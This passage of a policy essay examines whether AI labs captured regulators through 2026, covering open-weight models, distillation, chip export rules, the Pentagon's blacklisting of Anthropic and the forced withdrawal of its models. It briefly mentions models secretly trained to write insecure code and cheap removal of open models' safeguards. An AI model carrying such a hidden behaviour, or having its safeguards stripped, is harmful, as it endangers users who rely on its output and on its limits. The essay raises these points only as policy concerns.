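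Better evidence could come from the people who wrote the bills. A draft that lost its licensing requirement after a meeting with investors would be strong evidence, as would emails in which staff gave the danger of capture as the reason. Researchers could also ask the people who worked on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework why it stalled, much as Adler investigated the reasoning of Boston's officials. Without such evidence, the claim that the warnings worked is plausible but unproven.

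Even proof that Andreessen and Casado's arguments had defeated a licensing bill would not show that the public benefited. Both invest in AI, so the defeat would be a case of industry influence on policy. If licences would have created a cartel and added little safety, the investors saved the public from capture, but if licences would have prevented serious harm, they achieved capture through under-regulation.

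### Does a weak rule prove capture?

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, discusses Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's view that most claims of capture lack a rigorous account of what caused the policy. Their definition requires regulation to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, so a single weak law would not be enough. Claims of capture through under-regulation should meet the same standard as Stigler's claims about licences and quotas.

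Weak rules can come about without capture in at least three ways. Officials may believe that markets work better with little regulation. They may fear that rules would help China overtake the United States. Or they may want stronger rules but fail to agree on them. The table lists the signs of industry influence in the main cases beside other explanations.

| Weak or weaker rule | Sign of industry influence | Other explanation |
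|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escape the EU's high-risk category (2023) | The European Parliament's draft contained several of OpenAI's suggestions | Legislators may have had sound reasons to give general-purpose models separate duties |
| Wiener's cuts to SB 1047 and Newsom's veto (2024) | Wiener met several of Anthropic's requests; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | Newsom already feared over-regulation and objected that the bill ignored smaller models |
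| Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting order (2025) | Trump had wealthy supporters in the AI industry | He opposed his predecessor's policies and favoured light rules |
| Colorado's rewrite of its AI Act (2026) | xAI sued the state | The governor had doubts from the beginning, and local businesses wanted changes |
| Trump's cuts to his own executive order (2026) | Technology leaders called him before he cancelled the stronger version | He disliked parts of the text and already favoured light rules |
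| The White House Accord (2026) | Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it | The administration already preferred voluntary measures |

The accord and the executive order of 2026 are the best candidates for capture, because reporters traced specific contacts between industry figures and the president. The evidence that capture explains the repeal of Biden's order is much weaker. Birhane and colleagues note that Musk gave $250 million to groups that supported Trump before the 2024 election. But Musk had publicly backed SB 1047, which was stricter than Biden's order, that August, so his donations are poor evidence that he was paying for the order's repeal.

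The effect of rivalry with China is harder to separate from that of lobbying. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 many governments have come to believe, mistakenly, that removing safeguards and winning the AI race will make them safer. Officials who sincerely believe this would weaken rules even if no company asked them to. But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies regularly promoted this belief. To show that companies created the fear, a researcher would have to find officials who began to worry about China only after companies had lobbied them.

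Ideology alone does not explain Congress's record, because it would probably have united Republicans behind preemption, and in 2025 they could not agree on a version of it. Deadlock is a better explanation because it accounts for the failure of licensing, federal safety standards and preemption, whereas a Congress captured by the largest labs would probably have passed preemption. The Commerce Department's decision to force Anthropic to withdraw two models is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration did whatever the labs wanted.

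Capture through under-regulation is therefore a reasonable explanation for some decisions, mostly in the White House, but it hasn't been shown to explain AI policy as a whole. Even in those cases, someone who thinks current models pose little danger will see the shorter review and the voluntary accord as sensible restraint.

The harm from weak rules may also outlast the influence that caused it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He considers company influence reversible, because a government can decide to stop listening. But he thinks developing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo, since nobody could prove to other countries that every copy was gone. If he is right about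 the danger, a few years of capture could do permanent damage even if legislators later passed strict rules.

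## Were open-weight models regulated out of the market?

No American or European law bans open-weight models, and developers have published more capable ones every year since 2023. In 2026 the best open models were usually four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. Most of the best open models came from China. American measures hurt Chinese developers that year by limiting their access to chips and to the outputs of American models, but the officials and companies behind those measures mainly cited national security. A few American companies lead in revenue and computing power, but they did not gain that lead through a licensing law.

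### American policy on open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied open-weight models as Biden's executive order had requested. NTIA (2024) favoured wide access because small companies, researchers and non-profits can adapt downloadable models. It considered restricting the release of powerful models, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time".

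NTIA acknowledged that monitoring might produce the evidence to justify a restriction only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability, and by then nobody could recall the copies.

The Biden administration created an export control on model parameters in January 2025, as part of a larger rule on the spread of AI technology. The control applied only to models whose developers had not published the parameters, so it did not restrict open release. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on parameters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

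By 2025, official policy had moved towards promoting open models. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging them, and FedScoop quotes its argument that they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The policy also suited investors such as Andreessen, so it doesn't show that officials were ignoring industry.

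Congress has moved in the same direction. On 1 September 2026 it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the bill to anxiety about China's progress.

In Europe, the AI Act exempts most open-source models from some of its requirements. In the United States, the two models that the Commerce Department forced off the market in June 2026 were both closed. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone.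 Officials could not have forced a model off the market this way if its weights had already been published.

### How far behind are open models?

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta chose to publish its successors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its first open language model since 2019. The largest releases came in the summer of 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, and a preview of Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, released three days later.

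Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. The table gives its scores for some open and closed models, with its estimates of the computation used to train them. Epoch AI calls the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model and release date | Developer | Open weights? | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
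| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI (US) | No | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Alibaba (China) | Yes | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI (US) | Yes | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI (US) | No | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | DeepSeek (China) | Yes | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Moonshot (China) | Yes | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
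| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Moonshot (China) | Yes | 151.6 | no estimate |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | OpenAI (US) | No | 159.4 | no estimate |

Between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

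How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at three months for general ability in October 2025, four in May 2026, and about seven on a visual test of furniture assembly in September 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at cyberattack tasks and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's testing institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

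These numbers come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has kept growing since May. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to be permanently catching up, but warns that a single figure does not show which abilities they lack. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by American and British government testers, includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models.

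The number of people using open models is much harder to measure, since anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product, but the evidence points to heavy use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the semiconductor analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich, whereas they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

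They also report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison favors open models, because the figures are months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Even so, Fireworks' volume is too large to come mainly from hobbyists.

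On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese models. Slashdot quotes a CNBC report that Cursor's Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls Chinese labs "the global default for open-weight AI".

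### Would American rules have stopped Chinese models?

Ng, LeCun and Andreessen predicted in 2023 that rules in Washington and elsewhere would suppress open models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot do not need Washington's permission to train or publish models. If Congress had enacted the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, it might have stopped every American company from releasing a powerful open model, but Chinese models would probably still top the rankings. The success of Chinese models is therefore very weak evidence of how American rules treated open developers.

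Releases from companies inside the two jurisdictions are better evidence. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all released open models without needing a permit. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in the week the EU's duties for model providers began. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026, three months after California's SB 53 took effect. Mistral, a French company that has published open models since 2023, released a large new one in December 2025.

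These models are fewer and mostly weaker than the Chinese ones, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. Two days after gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher, and kept its parameters private. OpenAI was legally free to publish both, but it gave away the weaker model and sold access to the stronger one, as one would expect of a business even if nobody had ever proposed a rule.

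Meta, the main American champion of open models in 2023, has moved further from them. In April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as an online service. No new law required this. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which Meta opposed, and SB 53 treats open and closed models alike. Fear of future lawsuits may still have contributed. The Manhattan Institute wants a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who release open models and meet certain conditions. That proposal makes most sense if legal risk is holding American companies back.

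Some developers outside the law's reach have also made their models less freely available, which helps separate the effects of law from those of commerce. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Developers who want revenue have a reason to stop giving models away, wherever they are based.

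The committee itself attributes the shortage of American open models to price. It found that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers want, and that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) includes a letter in which the two committees' chairmen accepted that American companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise.

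### OpenAI's proposal to ban Chinese models

OpenAI came closest to asking for an open rival to be suppressed in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1. In the submission where it asked for relief from US state laws, it also described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. It proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

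OpenAI argued that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and that the Chinese government could make the company alter its models to cause harm. OpenAI compared building on DeepSeek's models with using network equipment from Huawei. The privacy argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what people type to China, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded model running on an American company's computers, because no data needs to be sent to DeepSeek. The argument about harmful alterations applies to both, since a developer could train a model to write insecure code in some situations, and users might not notice.

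A ban that covered downloaded models would have removed OpenAI's most capable free competitor from the American market. Such a ban fits the accusation Ng and Gurley made in 2023 better than anything OpenAI proposed that year. But Ng accused companies of spreading fear of human extinction, and in this submission OpenAI relied on fear of the Chinese government.

The proposal did not become a general ban. In April 2025 the House's China committee recommended that federal agencies and contractors not buy Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. OpenAI may have encouraged the recommendation, but DeepSeek's R1 had already alarmed Washington, and Congress had been restricting Huawei's equipment for years.

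The House investigation of 2026 ended with similar advice. Its 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring companies to document which models their products contain (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If Congress adopted these recommendations, government suppliers that use Kimi or GLM would have to switch, some of them to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the committees also recommended an American open-weight initiative, which would create new competition for both companies and which a Congress captured by the labs would be unlikely to propose.

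The committees also warn of misuse. They cite a September report by an unnamed American frontier developer that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. They add that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

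The developer that made the comparison competes with Z.ai, but better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which found that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The committees' worry is therefore reasonable, but keeping the model out of American government contracts would not stop a criminal from downloading it.

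### The campaign against distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The new model can cost much less to develop than the original because the developer only has to imitate good answers, not discover how to produce them. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

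In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk. The House committees opened their investigation about a week later, and the chairmen listed distillation among their concerns in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They later concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries.

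The think-tank researcher Mahmood (2026) told the China committee in April that China is short of capital, talent and semiconductors and so has to compete by illegitimate means. According to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, Representative Bill Huizenga has introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models.

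The labs have acted against distillation without waiting for a law. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the steps of Claude's reasoning. Zhou adds that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

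The safeguards seem to be working. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the release was delayed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation. This is only one person's account, and it is easier for a Chinese company to blame American obstruction than to admit to technical trouble. Still, the delay is consistent with the committees' finding.

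A company can limit how customers use its own service without capturing a regulator, even if the limits hurt competitors. Capture becomes possible when the labs ask the government to punish distillation. They have a fair case. If rivals can copy a model within months of its release, companies will have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the next one, and a copy may have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Developers who create thousands of fake accounts are also deliberately breaking a contract.

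The opposing argument is that a lab does not obviously own its model's answers. Newspapers and authors have sued OpenAI for training on their work without permission, so OpenAI is claiming a right over its models' answers that it disputes when others claim it over their own work. A broad law could also reach American start-ups and university researchers who train small models on Claude's answers. Huizenga's bill would not, because it targets foreign entities. A later version that covered everyone would be much better evidence that the labs wanted protection from competition in general.

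### The rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese companies got around this by renting chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks much of this renting. The department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

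The rule requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced American chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a Commerce Department measure in which one of Nvidia's H100 chips counts for about 15,800. A Chinese company can therefore rent about 760 H100s in one data centre, or in several linked ones, before anybody needs a licence.

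At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 760 chips would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that went into Kimi K2.5. A model that needed ten times as much would take six years. The threshold allows research and small models but not a competitive new flagship.

According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 might not appear until 2027. Both companies are still working, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times as large.

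The 2026 rule is the strongest measure against open-weight competitors in the record, and it uses a licence. Smith proposed in 2023 that governments license the data centres that host powerful models, although he meant American ones too. The rule differs from the accusers' prediction. It does not distinguish between open and closed models, so it also hurts Alibaba's private models, and it does not restrict American open developers. The restrictions behind it also began before the labs called for licensing, so the labs' warnings of 2023 cannot have started the policy.

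American AI developers gain from it nonetheless, though Nvidia loses customers. Anthropic asked the government in 2025 to control chip exports, and each month that Moonshot loses leaves Anthropic's customers with fewer cheap alternatives. American developers may also find more chips to rent, because Asian data centres have begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

One clause resembles the special treatment that Yandle thought a bootlegger would look for. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the supplier reports the transaction. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor may have to apply for one. The government's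 reason is that chips sent to these countries might end up in China, and an American company is probably easier to supervise. It is not known whether American cloud companies asked for the exemption, which would be important evidence on whether this part of the rule is capture.

### Why a few companies lead

Revenue is much more concentrated among AI companies than model capability is. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index, and the best from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were within 10 points of the leader. But Cloutier and colleagues estimated in August that Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year, and they said the market had been a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic until open models began to challenge it.

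The cost of computing explains most of the lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, and training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much. At the rental price assumed earlier, the final training runs would have cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5, $90 million for GPT-5 and $700 million for Grok 4. The leaders also need data centres to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. When capacity is short, companies that already have chips and money can sell more than newcomers.

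Training is a fixed cost, so it favors large companies in the way the accusers expected compliance costs to. A $700 million training run would take about 1 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $65 billion, and a start-up with $10 million in sales could not pay for it. OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. The hypothetical audit rule, at $5 million a year for each company, would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the largest run.

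The gap also predates the rules. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, at least 35 times as much as Falcon-40B, the open model whose training cost Kapoor and Narayanan estimated. Neither the United States nor Europe then had a law on frontier models. Altman was right when he told Booker that cost would limit the most advanced models to a few companies. The concentration claim has so far been wrong to blame regulation, because the market for frontier models became concentrated where nobody needed a licence.

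LeCun's fear that a few companies would control what people read and hear could still come true for economic reasons. Open models are the main obstacle. If customers can get the best model from a few months ago almost for free, the leading labs can charge a high price only for the progress made since then. Cloutier and colleagues write that investors worry about this because it would be disastrous for the labs' profit margins.

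Chip controls and anti-distillation measures could make concentration depend on government policy in a way it hasn't yet. If they slowed Moonshot's releases from one every six months to one a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind on average, even if each model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before.

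The chip rule doesn't restrict American open developers, so they provide a comparison group. If Chinese open models fall further behind in 2027 while American ones keep pace, the rule will probably be the reason, which would mean regulation increased the leaders' market share. If both fall behind, the more likely cause is the cost of training.

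## Did the labs that warned most loudly gain favour with governments?

If warning of catastrophe wins influence, officials should treat the labs that warn about it better than the labs that don't. The evidence for this is strongest in 2023, when people worried about AI risk had many contacts in Congress and the Biden administration. The evidence from 2025 onward suggests the opposite. Anthropic, whose leaders warned most insistently, had the worst public quarrels with the Trump administration of any American lab, although it never lost all its influence in Washington.

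### The fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) revealed that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped set up. Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading Schumer's work on AI. Another fellow, who had come to the Senate straight from a job at OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime with Hawley.

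Open Philanthropy had close ties to two labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement of May 2023.

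Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws affecting companies linked to their funder. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain.

The think tank RAND is a better example of influence than the fellows. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. In April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside Congress and told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He wanted licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, which would have affected open-weight developers most. He sent the email four weeks before Altman testified, so some of the staff who heard Altman's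 request may already have read a plan for carrying it out.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licences to Congress. In September 2023 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected the following week, presumably Biden's order on AI. Matheny had a reason to exaggerate RAND's influence when speaking to his own staff, but this is still the most direct claim that the network influenced a policy the government adopted.

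### Replies to the fellowship story

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk, or choose which offices they joined. His denial about screening is a little too strong. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy mentioned candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", although it also said that applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview.

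Zwetsloot argued more convincingly that Congress needs more experts "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying". Blumenthal had raised the same concern when he warned that the companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency. Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow from OpenAI was working on the licensing plan. Nobody has shown that the fellow wrote any of it.

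Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would help smaller competitors by burdening OpenAI and Anthropic. That depends on the exemptions. A licence that covered only the richest labs would help smaller firms, but one meant to stop powerful models from spreading would not.

Anthropic's position is the strongest reason to doubt that the network was working for the labs. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". So the lab with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy had publicly rejected the policy the network was supposedly trying to win for it. In Yandle's terms, most of the network were Baptists. Moskovitz was arguably also a bootlegger, since he owned part of Anthropic, though he promised to put any profit back into philanthropy.

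The network's advantage did not last. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a rival campaign by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were on the same side. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by AI in 2023, wanted to know by then exactly what harm a law would prevent. Congress never enacted the licensing plan, and Trump revoked Biden's order.

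### Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading.

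This was the same accusation made in 2023, except that it came from a senior official and concerned state laws instead of a federal licence.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing". Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow, and had proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it would make no sense to harm them.

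The exemption is a good answer to the charge of shutting out start-ups. Amodei slightly overstated it when he described SB 53 as applying only to the very largest companies, because the law also places lighter duties on small developers of very large models.

Sacks's phrase "principally responsible" is also hard to reconcile with the record. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken it. Anthropic took no official position on New York's RAISE Act while the legislature was considering it. Colorado's law was about discrimination. Sacks was right that Anthropic helped shape a state law, SB 53.

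Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) summarises his theory that Anthropic is seeking strict rules that only it could easily meet. None of the laws Anthropic had supported fits this description, because OpenAI and Google already had safety plans of their own.

### The Pentagon blacklist

When Amodei answered Sacks in 2025, he could cite a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Seven months after winning it, Anthropic was in a dispute over how the military could use its models, not over AI regulation. The dispute ended with Anthropic's exclusion from military work.

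According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to let the military use Claude, its main model, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance laws were written before AI made much more surveillance possible.

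On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

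The Pentagon's stated reason was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws, and also blocked the wider bans by Trump and Hegseth. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has it. Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them.

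On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that, in her view, a company that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not the kind of risk the law covers.

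On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

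If Lin is right, Anthropic lost government business because it spoke publicly about AI safety, and if the appeals court is right, it lost the business over contract terms. Either way, its warnings did not protect it. Agreeing to the Pentagon's terms probably mattered more than what a chief executive had said about extinction. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes that OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. OpenAI's Altman had signed the extinction statement, and xAI's Musk had been warning of catastrophe for years.

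Much of the industry took Anthropic's side in court. The docket lists briefs from four technology trade groups and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. One of the trade groups, CCIA, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Trade groups that dislike AI rules had their own reason to object, since the next administration could blacklist one of their members.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

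On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a different reason. Its order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026).

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) relies on Anthropic's account, in which the order cited "national security authorities". Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way round the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software flaws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The company thought the problem was narrow, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments",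 a remark quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to "security concerns" and calls it the first of its kind before a launch. Altman complied, but wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. When OpenAI announced the full launch in July, a White House official denied that the administration had approved it, saying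 that OpenAI did not need approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The labs' warnings may have contributed to these restrictions, which took Anthropic's own product off the market and so are unlikely to have given it an advantage over its rivals. In April Anthropic had withheld an earlier version of Mythos from the public because it could carry out cyberattacks, and gave it first to selected institutions so that they could prepare. It then released Fable with extra safeguards in June. Officials apparently believed the company about the danger but not about the safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that fear of cyberattacks pushed an administration committed to deregulation into "improvised regulation" twice that summer.

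### California and the European Union

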